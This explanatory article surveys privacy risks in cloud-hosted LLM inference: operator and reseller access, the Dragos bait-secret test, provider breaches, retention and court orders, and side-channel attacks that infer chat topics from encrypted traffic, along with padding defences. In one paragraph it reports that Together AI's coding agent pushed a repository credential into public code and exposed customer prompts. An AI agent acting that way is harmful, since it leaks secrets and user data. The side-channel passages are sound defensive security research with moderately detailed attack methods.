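# Privacy in cloud-hosted neural network inference: raw data, obfuscated data and the alternatives

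## How cloud inference works and where user data can be read

Cloud-hosted neural network inference means running a trained neural network on a remote computer and sending it a user's data over the internet. Most chatbots and many translation, dictation and image-recognition services work this way. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes mainly from a large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, which developers set by training the network on examples. Inference means using the trained network on a new input. The operator is whoever runs the computers that execute the model, and the term includes any reseller between the user and those computers.

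The operator's machine normally needs readable data to compute an answer, so a user who wants help with a medical letter has to send it in readable form. Companies mostly respond with promises about storage. Researchers have looked for stronger protections, including obfuscation, in which the device changes the data before sending it so that a model can still use it but a reader should not be able to recover the original. Obfuscation lacks the formal guarantee of encryption. The alternatives are splitting the network between device and cloud, computing on encrypted data, protecting the server's memory with special hardware, and running the model on the user's own machine.

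### From input to answer

The basic step of a neural network is a weighted sum. With weights (2, 3) and an input (5, 7), the computer multiplies each input number by its weight and adds the products to get 2 × 5 + 3 × 7 = 31. It then applies a nonlinear function to the result. A common one keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so 31 stays 31 while −11 would become 0. A layer of the network computes many such sums, each with its own weights, and the next layer takes the results as its input. The nonlinear step is necessary because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, so a hundred layers without it could do no more than one.

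A language model's software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up each token's embedding in a table. The embedding is a list of numbers that represents the token at the model's input. The model's layers transform these lists and mix information between them, so that "bank" in a sentence about rivers ends up with different numbers from "bank" in a sentence about loans. A list produced by an intermediate layer is called a hidden state. After the last layer, the model produces a score for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A reply of 500 tokens takes about 500 runs, and servers usually keep intermediate results in memory between runs to avoid recomputing them.

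Cloud inference can run without anyone reading the prompt, but the machine needs the actual numbers, and whoever controls the machine can copy them.

### Why devices send their data away

Offloading means having a remote computer do work that a device is too small to do itself. It is common because large models can need far more memory than a phone has. DeepSeek-V3, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek published the weights in a format that takes one byte each, according to *DeepSeek V3*, a set-up guide for the model-serving program vLLM, so the weights alone need 671 GB. Willison (2024) added up the published files and got 687.9 GB for 685 billion parameters, which is also about one byte each. An iPhone 18 Pro has 12 GB of memory, according to MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro and iPhone 18 Pro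 Max* (2026), so holding the 671 GB of weights would take the full memory of 56 phones.

Even compressed to half a byte per weight, DeepSeek-V3 needs about 336 GB. It uses only 37 billion of its parameters for any given token, but the selection changes from token to token, so all of them have to stay available. At one byte each, those 37 billion alone would take up three times the phone's memory. The default set-up in the vLLM guide uses eight data-centre graphics processors. Models are also still growing. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) lists 1.6 trillion parameters for the larger version, while the iPhone 18 Pro has no more memory than the 17 Pro.

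Smaller models can run on phones, though not every phone has enough memory for them. MacRumors' *iPhone 18 to Pack 12GB of RAM for Smarter Siri Features* (2026) reports that the features built on the strongest version of Apple's on-device model need 12 GB, which rules out the ordinary iPhone 17 with its 8 GB.

Even with enough memory, users can't run a closed model on their own machines, because the companies that sell access to it want to keep its weights secret. Users have to send their questions to the model instead. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026), which proposes a protected-hardware scheme for cloud models, requires any safeguard for the client's data to keep the model confidential too.

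### At rest, in transit, in use

Security engineers distinguish three states of data, which *Privacy and Security Implications of Cloud-Based AI Services* (Luqman, Mahesh and Chattopadhyay, 2024) defines by where the data is. Data at rest is on a storage device. Data in transit is moving between machines. Data in use is being processed by a program and is in main memory and the processor's caches and registers. A chat message is in transit on its way to the server, in use while the model computes, and at rest if the server writes it to a log.

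Ordinary encryption protects data well in storage and in transit, because disks and networks don't need to process the contents. Inference does, so ordinary encryption can't protect the data at that stage.

The toy sum shows why a server cannot apply its weights to ordinary ciphertext and return a useful result. Suppose the device encrypts the input (5, 7) with a secret key (204, 9) by writing the numbers in binary and flipping each input bit wherever the key has a 1. The 5 becomes 201 and the 7 becomes 14. Common ciphers for web traffic do essentially this, with a long, unpredictable stream of key bits. The server, which has no key, applies its weights to the ciphertext (201, 14) and gets 2 × 201 + 3 × 14 = 444, but the right answer is 31. Decrypting 444 with the first key number gives 368, and with the second, 437. Even the key's owner cannot recover 31 from 444, because other ciphertexts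 give the same total. For example, (198, 16) also gives 444, but it decrypts to (10, 25), whose true sum is 95.

So the server must decrypt the data before computing on it. *Faster CryptoNets* (Chou, Beal and colleagues, 2018) notes that the user must therefore give the server the key along with the encrypted data, after which it is hard to guarantee or prove that the host kept no copy. IBM's *What is confidential computing?* states that software in general must have data unencrypted in memory before processing it.

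A different cipher can solve the first half of the problem. If the device had reached (201, 14) by adding secret numbers, 196 to the 5 and 7 to the 7, someone who knew those numbers and the weights could subtract 2 × 196 + 3 × 7 = 413 from 444 and recover 31. This method fails at the nonlinear step. With weights (2, −3), the true sum is −11, which the network should turn into 0. The server computes 360 instead and leaves it unchanged because it is positive. Subtracting the mask, now 371, then gives −11 instead of 0. Much of the difficulty of computing on encrypted data comes from this nonlinear step.

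### Who can read the memory

Once the server has decrypted a prompt, the operator's staff can read it. For example, an engineer with administrative access can copy the server's memory or switch on logging. *Ask in the Crowd* (2026), a paper on hiding prompts among decoys, notes that users of commercial language models send their prompts word for word to central servers, which may log them persistently.

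Intruders gain whatever access to user data the operator had. After planting fake credentials in test prompts, Moore (2026) reported in *Three breaches, endless leaks* that prompts had been stolen from three providers that November.

Resellers are easier to overlook. Many developers reach models through an aggregator, a service that takes requests through one interface and passes them to the companies that run the models, sometimes through further middlemen. Every company in that chain receives the complete prompt and reply, according to the anoni.net community's *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a Chinese-language digest of the same findings. On some resale marketplaces, requests go to the lowest bidder, and a seller can read prompts by turning on request logs. Users often have no way to know how long the chain is, and the aggregator may not know either. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents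 on Inference Providers* (2026) lists, as work still in progress, checks of network paths for cases where providers forward requests to third parties.

Courts can order an operator to preserve records or hand them over, but this power covers only records the operator holds in readable form. This is one practical difference between an operator that promises not to read user data and one that is unable to read it.

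The last group is other customers. Operators serve many people from one machine because it is cheaper, so the software has to keep each customer's data separate. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama, 2026) tested this separation in llama.cpp, an open-source program for running language models, and found that one logged-in client could restore another client's saved conversation in all 200 trials. The program also caches its intermediate results for the opening of a prompt and reuses them when another prompt begins with the same words, so the second request comes back faster. An attacker who guesses an opening can therefore learn from the delay whether somebody else has recently used it. In the paper's tests, the delays separated reused from fresh openings perfectly, even over a real long-distance connection with an average round trip of 78.4 milliseconds. llama.cpp mostly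 runs on personal machines and small servers, and a large provider's software may isolate customers better, but any operator that shares a cache between customers creates the same risk.

### Curious operators and dishonest ones

How much protection a user needs depends on what the operator is prepared to do. Most research on private inference assumes an honest-but-curious operator, which runs the service correctly but tries to learn what users sent. Such an operator can still be a capable attacker. *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)* (2026) proposes an obfuscation scheme for language models. In its threat model, the server can inspect the model and see everything that goes in and out, and it knows how the obfuscation works. An attacker who designs an attack around a known defence is called adaptive. It seems right to plan for adaptive attackers,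 since an operator that offers such a scheme presumably knows how it works.

A tampering operator might swap the model for a cheaper one, alter the replies or run different software from what it advertises. Papers often exclude this case. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) describes a server that computes on encrypted prompts, but it excludes malicious servers and side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from by-products such as timing. It also treats the length of the prompt as public.

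The honest-but-curious assumption suits a reputable company whose employees might snoop or whose logs are kept too long. It doesn't suit an attacker who has broken into the server, because the attacker has no reason to follow the protocol. How much this matters depends on the design. If the device sends one obfuscated message and receives one answer, tampering can ruin the answer but reveals little more about the message. If the device and server exchange many messages, a server that breaks the protocol may learn more in each round.

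### What each remedy asks the user to trust

Leroux, Verbelen and colleagues argued in *Privacy Aware Offloading of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that encryption protects data only until it reaches the computing node, where the operator, or worse, a third party who has compromised the node, can access the raw data. They therefore proposed that the device obfuscate the data before sending it, so that a human eavesdropper can't understand it but a network trained on ordinary data can still use it. They tried this on small images.

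The usual alternative is to send raw data and rely on the provider's promise about how it will handle that data. The strongest common promise is zero data retention, under which a provider agrees not to store prompts and responses after answering. This covers only data at rest, so the prompt is still readable while the model processes it. The promise also binds only the company that made it.

Obfuscation replaces that promise with the assumption that nobody can undo the transformation. *PromptGraph* (2026) describes a modest version, in which a program on the device replaces sensitive values with placeholders and restores them in the reply, using a table that never leaves the device. The server's operator can still read the rest of the prompt and the whole response before restoration, and can try to guess the hidden values, or at least their type, from that context. The operator can also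 keep the data and try again years later with better tools.

Split inference runs a network's first layers on the device and the rest in the cloud, so the device sends hidden states instead of raw data. The split can come as early as the embedding step. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (2026) describes an earlier scheme, Split-and-Denoise, in which the device performs only that step and adds random noise before sending the result. Without the noise, anyone with the same embedding table could find the matching token, because each embedding is a row in that table. A later split moves the data further from the original text, but the device has to store and run more of the model, and the operator has to share those layers.

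Homomorphic encryption lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. It resembles the additive trick above but is far more secure. Secure multiparty computation lets several parties compute a result together without showing each other their inputs. Both keep the prompt unreadable during the calculation, but they are slower than ordinary computation. Chou and colleagues wrote in 2018 that a plain network answered in milliseconds while encrypted ones needed minutes or hours per example.

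Protected hardware, also called a trusted execution environment, is a processor mode that shields a program's memory from the machine's owner. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft report from the US standards institute NIST, presents it as a way to extend encryption to data in use. Luqman and colleagues explain that these designs encrypt data in main memory but keep it in clear text in the processor's caches and registers during computation. The hardware signs a certificate, called an attestation, of which code is running, so users can check what they are connecting to. Users then rely on the chip maker's design and keys instead of the operator's good behaviour.

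Running a model locally removes the cloud operator, but the model must fit on the user's machine. According to the anoni.net digest, the cheapest complete machine among the self-hosting examples listed by Moore's company, Dragos, costs $6,950, and Ollama, a popular program for running models at home, has a cloud mode that sends the work to remote servers. Prompts can still be exposed on the user's own computer. Ibrahim and colleagues recovered prompts from its memory after the model had finished, because several plain-text copies remained there, and found desktop applications saving prompts to disk unencrypted. They also fed the model loader malformed files for 24 hours, and none of the more than 12 million attempts caused a crash. Their scan on 4 July 2026 found 32,723 Ollama installations that anyone on the internet could reach.

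The table sets out where each arrangement leaves the user's trust.

| Option | What the operator receives | What the user must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data plus a promise | The full prompt, readable | Every company in the chain, its staff and its defences against intruders |
| Obfuscated data | A transformed version of the data | That no attacker, now or later, can reverse the transformation or infer much from what remains |
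| Split inference | Hidden states from an early layer, sometimes with noise | That hidden states do not give the input away, and that the device's share of the model is sound |
| Encrypted computation | Ciphertext, plus public facts such as prompt length | The mathematical assumption behind the cipher and the software on the device; with multiparty computation, also that the parties do not collude |
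| Protected hardware | Encrypted data that only the shielded program can open | The chip maker, the attestation and the code running inside |
| Local model | Nothing | The user's own computer, the model-running software and the other programs on the machine |

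## Field tests and incidents at inference providers

A user of a cloud model sees only its replies, so it's hard to check whether the operator keeps its privacy promises. From July to November 2026, a team at the industrial security company Dragos, led by its chief research officer, HD Moore, tested this by sending nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained fake secrets, and the team watched for anyone who tried to use them.

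### How the bait worked

*Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) lists four kinds of planted secret: keys for Amazon's cloud service AWS, passwords for remote servers, unique web links and references to private code repositories. The AWS keys worked, but they belonged to empty accounts. Each secret appeared in only one prompt, sent to one provider, and Moore's team controlled the systems that would receive any attempt to use it. If someone logged in to AWS with a planted key, the team could look up which prompt had carried it and conclude that a person or program somewhere on the prompt's route had read it, because nobody could plausibly have guessed the key.

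Finding the source of a leak is harder than detecting one. Faisal writes that a planted secret, if someone used it, would reveal exactly which link in the chain had leaked it. That seems too strong, because if the provider passed the request on to another company, the secret only narrows the search to that route. Comparing routes can help. If secrets sent through three resellers of the same model are all used, the company running the model becomes the likely source, although three separate leaks remain possible.

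The test also misses thieves who want business plans or training data, because they have no reason to try an AWS key, and people who only watch the encrypted traffic, because they never see the bait. The findings are therefore a lower bound on how many prompts outsiders read.

### Three breached providers

Attackers were stealing data from at least three hosting providers, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them. The earliest breach dated back to mid-July. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) gives the most detail on the largest breach. During a few short periods in late October, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent to that provider, including a couple of hundred planted AWS keys. Within hours they were trying some of the keys. They also searched for more passwords and keys, tried to create accounts for themselves,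 and made tens of thousands of calls to AWS with the planted keys. On 1 November the same attacker began using ARTEX, an AI-driven penetration-testing tool. Faisal adds that one key planted on 21 October was first used the next day and was still in use three weeks later.

Dragos could only observe its own prompts, but it inferred that the attackers almost certainly copied real customers' requests too, since the providers processed those alongside the bait. The inference is reasonable, but attackers who took only requests containing strings that look like credentials would also have caught every Dragos prompt, and might have left most ordinary conversations alone. In that case, the customers at risk would mainly be those who had pasted in keys or passwords.

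The test results don't give a reliable breach rate for the industry. Two hundred keys out of nearly two million prompts is about one in ten thousand, but that figure mostly reflects how many test prompts happened to reach one provider during the theft. For Dragos's prompts during the theft windows, the rate was 100%. *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security* (Rašić, 2026) notes that the aggregator OpenRouter advertises more than 80 providers. Three out of 80 would not be the industry's breach rate either, because Dragos chose which services to test and three is only the number it caught.

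### Readers who did not need to break in

Some of the people who read the prompts were marketplace resellers, who could see them in their ordinary request logs. The anoni.net community's *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that those Dragos traced looked like individuals on home internet connections, who tried to log in to the test servers one attempt at a time. This looks more like people going through logs by hand than an organised operation. Dragos did not name the marketplace.

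The most widespread case involved a Chinese AI lab whose systems, between July and October, opened the links in more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to its models. The share was about two-thirds among requests marked "no data collection" or zero data retention, so there is no sign that the privacy setting reduced link collection. The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Dragos identified the company as MiniMax.

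An opened link is weaker evidence of wrongdoing than a used key. Security software opens links to check for malware, chat programs open them to build previews, and a model with web access may open one to answer the question. Timing can help separate these cases. *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다* (송, 2026), a Korean news report, gives a delay of 40 to 130 hours before the test links were opened. A model looking up a page for its answer would not take that long, so something must have stored the links. Faisal describes another case, in which a planted link appeared in an internal chat at a Chinese company 24 days after the original request, which automatic scanning alone can't easily explain.

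Dragos also recorded large US providers coming back to open links after a request, so the behaviour isn't specific to one country or company.

### How the companies responded

OpenRouter announced on 22 November that it had removed three providers and withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's entry point for one model). Dragos had flagged some of the providers behind these endpoints, and OpenRouter included the others as a precaution. It notified customers who might be affected, said the findings showed no breach of its own systems, and began adapting the bait method to run such checks continuously. Endpoints must pass validation to regain zero-retention status.

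As of 1 December OpenRouter had not named the three companies it removed. They may not be the same three that Dragos found breached, since OpenRouter said it acted on its own investigations. Its notice links to statements from Novita, Together AI and Phala, which runs models on protected hardware. OpenRouter said not every affected provider had posted one.

According to the anoni.net community's summary, MiniMax explained on 24 November that its security monitoring system had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them in security logs and automatically opened some of them. Some of these requests were marked for zero data retention. MiniMax said that it had switched the mechanism off on the forwarding paths it had confirmed and had deleted the stored links. It also said that, apart from the opened links, it had found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or responses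 had reached third parties.

This explanation fits the delayed visits well enough. In giving it, MiniMax also concedes the main point, because copying links out of a zero-retention request and writing them to a log is data retention. Private links can be sensitive, for instance when anyone who has the address can open the document. Outsiders cannot easily check the rest of MiniMax's account, and deleting the stored links was good for customers but left less to examine. Two days later Reuters still described the parties who had opened the links as unidentified, according to Le Monde Informatique's *MiniMax visé par des soupçons d'exposition de données, Apple retire Talkie* (2026).

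Companies that resell MiniMax models were more cautious. OpenRouter emailed users that third parties might have read prompts sent to MiniMax models and the outputs, and advised them to change their keys. Atlas Cloud told customers to assume that any secrets they had sent to three of the models were exposed. The resellers could not rule out that someone had read full conversations, and changing a key takes little effort, so neither warning is evidence that anyone did.

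### What zero data retention covers

Developers usually get zero data retention through a contract or a setting on each request. On OpenRouter, one setting sends requests only to endpoints that qualify for zero retention. A separate setting controls whether providers may store data, and allows it by default. A third, in the account settings, excludes providers that train models on user data, but not those that store it for other purposes. A developer who changes only this third setting may well believe that no provider is storing the prompts.

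The setting affects where the request goes, but not what the receiving company's software does or what happens further down the chain. Rašić calls it "sort of a wish, not a hard rule" and argues that there was no security breach in the OpenRouter case, only providers breaking their word. That fairly describes the link collection, but not the three break-ins, where a provider could have kept its promise and still lost the data. As Moore wrote, "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside." In two of the break-ins, the stolen requests included some marked for zero retention.

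Zero retention is still worth having, because many leaks come from stored copies.

### Leaks and court orders that reach stored copies

Together AI, one of the providers on OpenRouter's list, leaked prompts that it had saved for software testing. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company collected samples of requests to three models, mainly on four days in June and July 2026, and stored them in a private repository. One of its AI coding agents then put a credential for that repository into the company's public code. An outsider found the credential and downloaded the samples, which included five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted. The company said it had authorised the collection. If it had not kept the samples, the leaked credential would not have exposed these prompts.

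In January 2025 the cloud security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. *Wiz Research Uncovers Exposed DeepSeek Database Leaking Sensitive Information, Including Chat History* (Nagli, 2025) reports that the database held more than a million log entries, including secret keys and users' chat messages in plain text, and that a visitor could have taken full control of it. DeepSeek closed the database soon after Wiz reported the problem.

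In October 2026, the news site Cybernews found a similar mistake at 302.ai, an AI platform. An open storage area held 17.6 million files. Over 144,000 of them were logs of AI chats with users' personal details in them, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026). Nobody has confirmed that a malicious visitor got in. Discoveries like these show that outsiders could have read the data, while the Dragos bait shows that somebody did. However, an open database also shows how much real customer data was at risk, which a test using only artificial prompts cannot do.

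Courts can also demand access to stored copies, even when there has been no security mistake. The New York Times and other publishers had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence. In May 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. Until then OpenAI had normally erased a chat within 30 days of the user deleting it. OpenAI explained the order's scope the following month in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands in order to protect user privacy* (2025). The order covered free and paid consumer ChatGPT accounts, as well as developers without a zero-retention agreement, under which OpenAI stores nothing. It did not cover business and university subscriptions.

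OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025. That November the court ordered the company to hand over a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. For users with ordinary accounts, OpenAI's promise to delete their chats depended on whether anybody sued the company. Developers with zero retention were much better protected here than in the Dragos test, because OpenAI had no records of theirs to preserve.

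Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026) traces a fault at the company to a configuration mismatch, which triggered a bug in the model-serving program SGLang. The bug exposed parts of the cache of intermediate results across requests. Because the fault concerned data in use, a promise not to store prompts afterwards would not have prevented it.

### Written policies and what people type

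Most users can't test a provider by planting two million fake secrets, so they have to rely on its written policy. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) compared the policies of six US developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some kept the chats indefinitely. Four appeared to train on children's chats. The policies often left out essential information about the companies' practices.

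The findings are qualified with "appeared" because the researchers worked from documents, which could establish what a company had reserved the right to do and sometimes what it had failed to mention. A company may collect less than its policy allows, or more, as the link collection on zero-retention requests showed. Policies also change, so what a user learns from reading one can be out of date within months. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it would begin training on the chats of consumers who did not opt out, and would keep those chats for up to five years instead of 30 days.

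Since August 2023, rules in mainland China have forbidden providers of generative AI services from unlawfully retaining records that can identify a user, or passing users' inputs to others. The anoni.net community points out that these rules apply only to services offered to the public inside mainland China. A developer elsewhere who uses a Chinese model through an American aggregator therefore seems to get little protection from them.

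How much this matters depends on what people send. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak et al., 2024) studied conversations from WildChat, a collection of about a million chats from people who got free access to ChatGPT and agreed to share their logs. Personally identifiable information, such as names and contact details, appeared in 48% of the translation chats and 16% of the code-editing chats. Users might not feel that they are disclosing anything in these tasks, because the details are in a letter or file that they paste in whole.

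The researchers also found that searching for identifiers misses much of what is sensitive. People wrote in detail about their sexual preferences and drug habits, often without including a name or address that a filter could catch. Removing names before the prompt leaves the device would not remove these details.

Some of the 48% may be harmless, because an automatic search for names can't easily tell a user's own name from that of a politician or a fictional character. People who knew that researchers would read their chats may have held back, or the offer of free access may have attracted people who cared less about privacy. Business use probably looks different, because companies send source code and customer records that rarely appear in a public chat collection. The study shows that real prompts often contain private details, including in tasks where people may not expect it, but it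 can't show how many of those prompts a stranger has read.

### Servers that users run themselves

Self-hosting a model removes the provider, but the user then has to secure the server, and many don't. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 AI endpoints exposed on the open internet, only 2% of which required authentication. Some of these are probably among the open Ollama installations that Ibrahim and colleagues counted, so the two totals shouldn't be added together.

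An open endpoint at least lets strangers send their own requests. Whether they can also read the owner's prompts or get other data depends on the software and on what it saves. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026), a Microsoft security analysis, examines real attacks on exposed AI systems, including ones on LiteLLM, a gateway program that companies install to pass their requests to various models. The attackers collected credentials, set up lasting access, and used the machines to mine cryptocurrency. A break-in at a gateway is particularly serious because the gateway usually holds the keys to every model service the company uses, and all the prompts pass through it.

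## Measurements of encrypted traffic

In these cases, outsiders obtained prompts that software at a provider, reseller or gateway had already decrypted. An eavesdropper on the network between user and server, such as an internet provider, a government agency or someone on the same Wi-Fi, sees only encrypted traffic. That traffic still shows the size, timing, direction and number of packets, the units in which networks carry data.

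### Why a streamed reply leaves a pattern

Chat services encrypt their traffic with TLS, the protocol behind the padlock in a browser's address bar. TLS hides the content of a message but not its size, because the encrypted message is as long as the original plus a fixed number of bytes.

The sizes of encrypted messages would reveal little if the server sent each reply in one piece, but most chatbots stream their replies, sending each token as soon as the model produces it. Suppose the reply is "Rest your left knee." and every message carries 100 bytes of fixed wrapping. Tokens usually include the space before a word, so the messages are 104, 105, 105, 105 and 101 bytes long. An eavesdropper who subtracts 100 from each gets the token lengths 4, 5, 5, 5 and 1. "Sell your gold coin." has the same token lengths, so the eavesdropper can't tell which sentence was sent from the lengths alone, but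 can rule out almost every other sentence.

*Time Will Tell* (2024) shows that the total time a model takes to respond reveals roughly how many tokens it wrote. The paper uses this count to help infer the language, because languages need different numbers of tokens for the same amount of text.

### Rebuilding replies from token lengths

Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, examined 16 AI services and found that 11 leaked token lengths and three more might. Recovering text from these lengths is difficult because many texts fit the same ones. English has at least 880 four-letter nouns and 905 five-letter ones, so a sentence with one blank of each kind has nearly 800,000 possible completions.

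The researchers trained two language models to guess a reply's text from its token lengths. The first guessed the opening segment, roughly a sentence, and the second guessed each later segment, using the previous guess as context. Segments are easy to find because a one-character token is almost always a punctuation mark. Training on about 550,000 GPT-4 replies taught the models the assistant's stock phrases. When the team trained on ordinary text instead, the success rate for opening segments fell from about 55% to 5%.

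On 10,000 new GPT-4 replies, the attack recovered the topic of 54.5% of the opening segments and came very close to the wording of 28.9%. For whole replies, the rates were 38% for the topic and 5.5% for close wording. The paper's abstract presents the opening-segment figures as shares of replies, and later work repeats this. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), for example, gives the published version's slightly lower figure for close wording as 27% of responses.

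The standard for counting a topic as recovered was also loose. A guess that certain foods help with weight loss and inflammation counted as a success, although the real reply was about mental focus and productivity. An eavesdropper would learn that the user had asked about diet, but would be wrong about why.

The team then captured live traffic from four services run by OpenAI and Microsoft. Success rates on opening segments ranged from 18% on OpenAI's programming interface (API), which sent tokens in pairs, to 53% on its marketplace of custom assistants. Because the test had no target topic, it had no false-alarm rate and required no assumption about the share of target conversations. Wrong guesses can still be hard to recognise because the model writes fluent sentences even when it is wrong. For example, it reconstructed a reply about cider in Normandy as one about coral bleaching.

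According to *SkillWatermark* (2026), padding and grouping of tokens have since made this attack ineffective.

### Timing differences from faster generation

Providers speed up large models with methods such as speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. This takes much less time than generating them one by one with the large model. If the large model rejects a token, it discards it and the rest of the draft. Predictable text therefore arrives faster than surprising text, so the pauses between packets carry information about the content.

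In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, Carlini and Nasr (2024) tested timing attacks on open-source systems and on two commercial model families, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude. On the open-source systems, a simulated user was equally likely to ask for medical advice or coding help. After about ten messages, the attack identified the topic correctly in 89.5% to 99.8% of cases, depending on the method used to speed up inference. On the ChatGPT website, its accuracy from a single message was 79% with GPT-4 and 82% with GPT-4o, using packet sizes as well as timing. It also identified the user's language, out of ten, with about 50% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing.

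Distinguishing two equally common topics is much easier than real surveillance. If only one conversation in 10,000 were about the target topic, and the attack misclassified 18% of conversations both on and off that topic, it would raise about 2,200 false alarms for each conversation it correctly flagged.

The signatures can also go out of date. Carlini and Nasr trained their attack on one day and ran it repeatedly for a month. It kept working on Claude and slowly weakened on GPT-4. On GPT-3.5 it suddenly became no better than guessing, presumably because OpenAI had changed how it served the model.

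Heavy server load makes timing noisier, but packet sizes can reveal the same behaviour, because a step produces more data when the large model accepts many drafted tokens. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (2024) used packet sizes to attack a remote server. Under simulated heavy load, the earlier timing attack's accuracy fell to 6.4%, while the size-based attack was unaffected. According to the abstract that Schneier reprinted in *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*, the attacker could tell which of 50 known prompts a user had sent with over 75% accuracy, against 2% for guessing. Accuracy was above 75% for all four speculative-decoding methods at a low randomness setting, but fell to 24% for one method when replies were more random.

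### Whisper Leak and the problem of rare topics

*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested whether an eavesdropper could pick out the few people asking about a forbidden subject, the most realistic surveillance scenario of the three studies. The two Microsoft researchers chose the legality of money laundering as the subject and used a language model to write 100 versions of the question. They sent each version 100 times to 28 models from major providers, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted replies, holding back 20 of the 100 versions for testing.

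The study's main score combines precision, the share of flagged conversations that are about the target topic, with recall, the share of conversations on that topic that are flagged. A perfect classifier would score 100%, and guessing would score about 50% on this test. The best classifier scored above 97% on 17 of the 28 models, and the lowest score was 71%, on an Amazon model. Scores also varied by provider. For GPT-4.1 mini, the score was 98.0% when OpenAI hosted the model and 89.7% when Microsoft did.

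The researchers then projected the results to a case with 10,000 ordinary conversations for each target one. For 17 models, the attacker could catch a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms, and for eight of those 17, the attacker could catch half. For another eight models, more than 97% of the conversations the attacker flagged would be ordinary ones, even if the attacker tried to catch only 5% of the target conversations.

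The projection of 100% precision is much less certain than it sounds. It seems to rest on about 2,340 ordinary test questions, a fifth of the Quora set. Several models have a projected precision of exactly 10.5% when they catch half the targets, which is what a single false alarm among 2,340 questions would produce. One mistake would therefore lower the projected precision from 100% to 10.5%. Even with no false alarms in 2,340 questions, the true rate could still be about one in 800, and an attacker who caught half the targets would then get about 25 false alarms for each correct flag. Microsoft's own account, *Whisper Leak* (2025), warns that the estimates are projections limited by the amount and variety of the test data.

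The target was also unusually narrow. A hundred versions of one legal question get similar answers, whereas "political dissent", one of the uses the researchers worry about, covers many different conversations. Probably few of the Quora questions were on similar topics, such as tax evasion. However, the attack improved with more training data, and the researchers didn't test long conversations or several conversations from one user, which would give an eavesdropper more data.

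### Padding, batching and their costs

Providers can pad each message with a random amount of meaningless text, so its size no longer gives the token's length. They can also batch several tokens into one message or mix in fake packets. McDonald and Bar Or tried all three against GPT-4o mini, which they chose because it was highly vulnerable and the remedies worked poorly on it.

| Remedy | Host of GPT-4o mini | Attack score before | Attack score after | Cost |
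|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Microsoft | 97.5% | 92.9% | More data to send |
| Five tokens per message | OpenAI | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in bursts |
| Fake packets at random intervals | OpenAI | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

Batching worked much better on most other models, although batch size doesn't reliably predict how much protection it gives. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models already sent about 4.4 tokens per message, but the attack identified a fifth of the targets without a false alarm. Random delays obscure the timing but protect less than sending equal-sized packets at a constant rate, which uses more bandwidth and slows the reply.

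Microsoft says that padding on Azure has reduced the attack to a level it no longer considers a practical risk. A score of 92.9% is compatible with this assessment because nearly half of the test conversations were about the target topic. When targets are rare, even a small rise in false alarms can make the flags useless. McDonald and Bar Or add that better attacks could change the assessment.

Cloudflare adopted padding in March 2024 after Weiss's team contacted it, according to its *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products*. McDonald and Bar Or notified 28 providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced protections in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while other providers declined or never replied. OpenAI pads its streamed API replies by default, but developers can switch the padding off to save bandwidth if they trust the network, according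 to its reference page *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*.

Padding between OpenAI and a developer's server does not protect the connection between that server and the user. In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared seven common ways of building a chat service and found only one that was fully protected, the chatbots that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run themselves. An app built on one of their models often streams the reply to its own users token by token, which brings back the original leak. The researchers' classifier, choosing among ten medical topics, was right 73% of the time on traffic from the GPT-4o API, which at the time grouped tokens without padding them, and 92% of the time on traffic from a GPT-based chatbot with its own web page.

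Zhang and colleagues also report recovering the text of conversations with an average success rate of 95%, where success means at least 50% similarity to the original. Their medical prompts followed a fixed format. The attack started from similar prompts in its own collection, and these already had an average similarity of 94% to the originals. The topic results are therefore stronger evidence of a leak than the recovered text.

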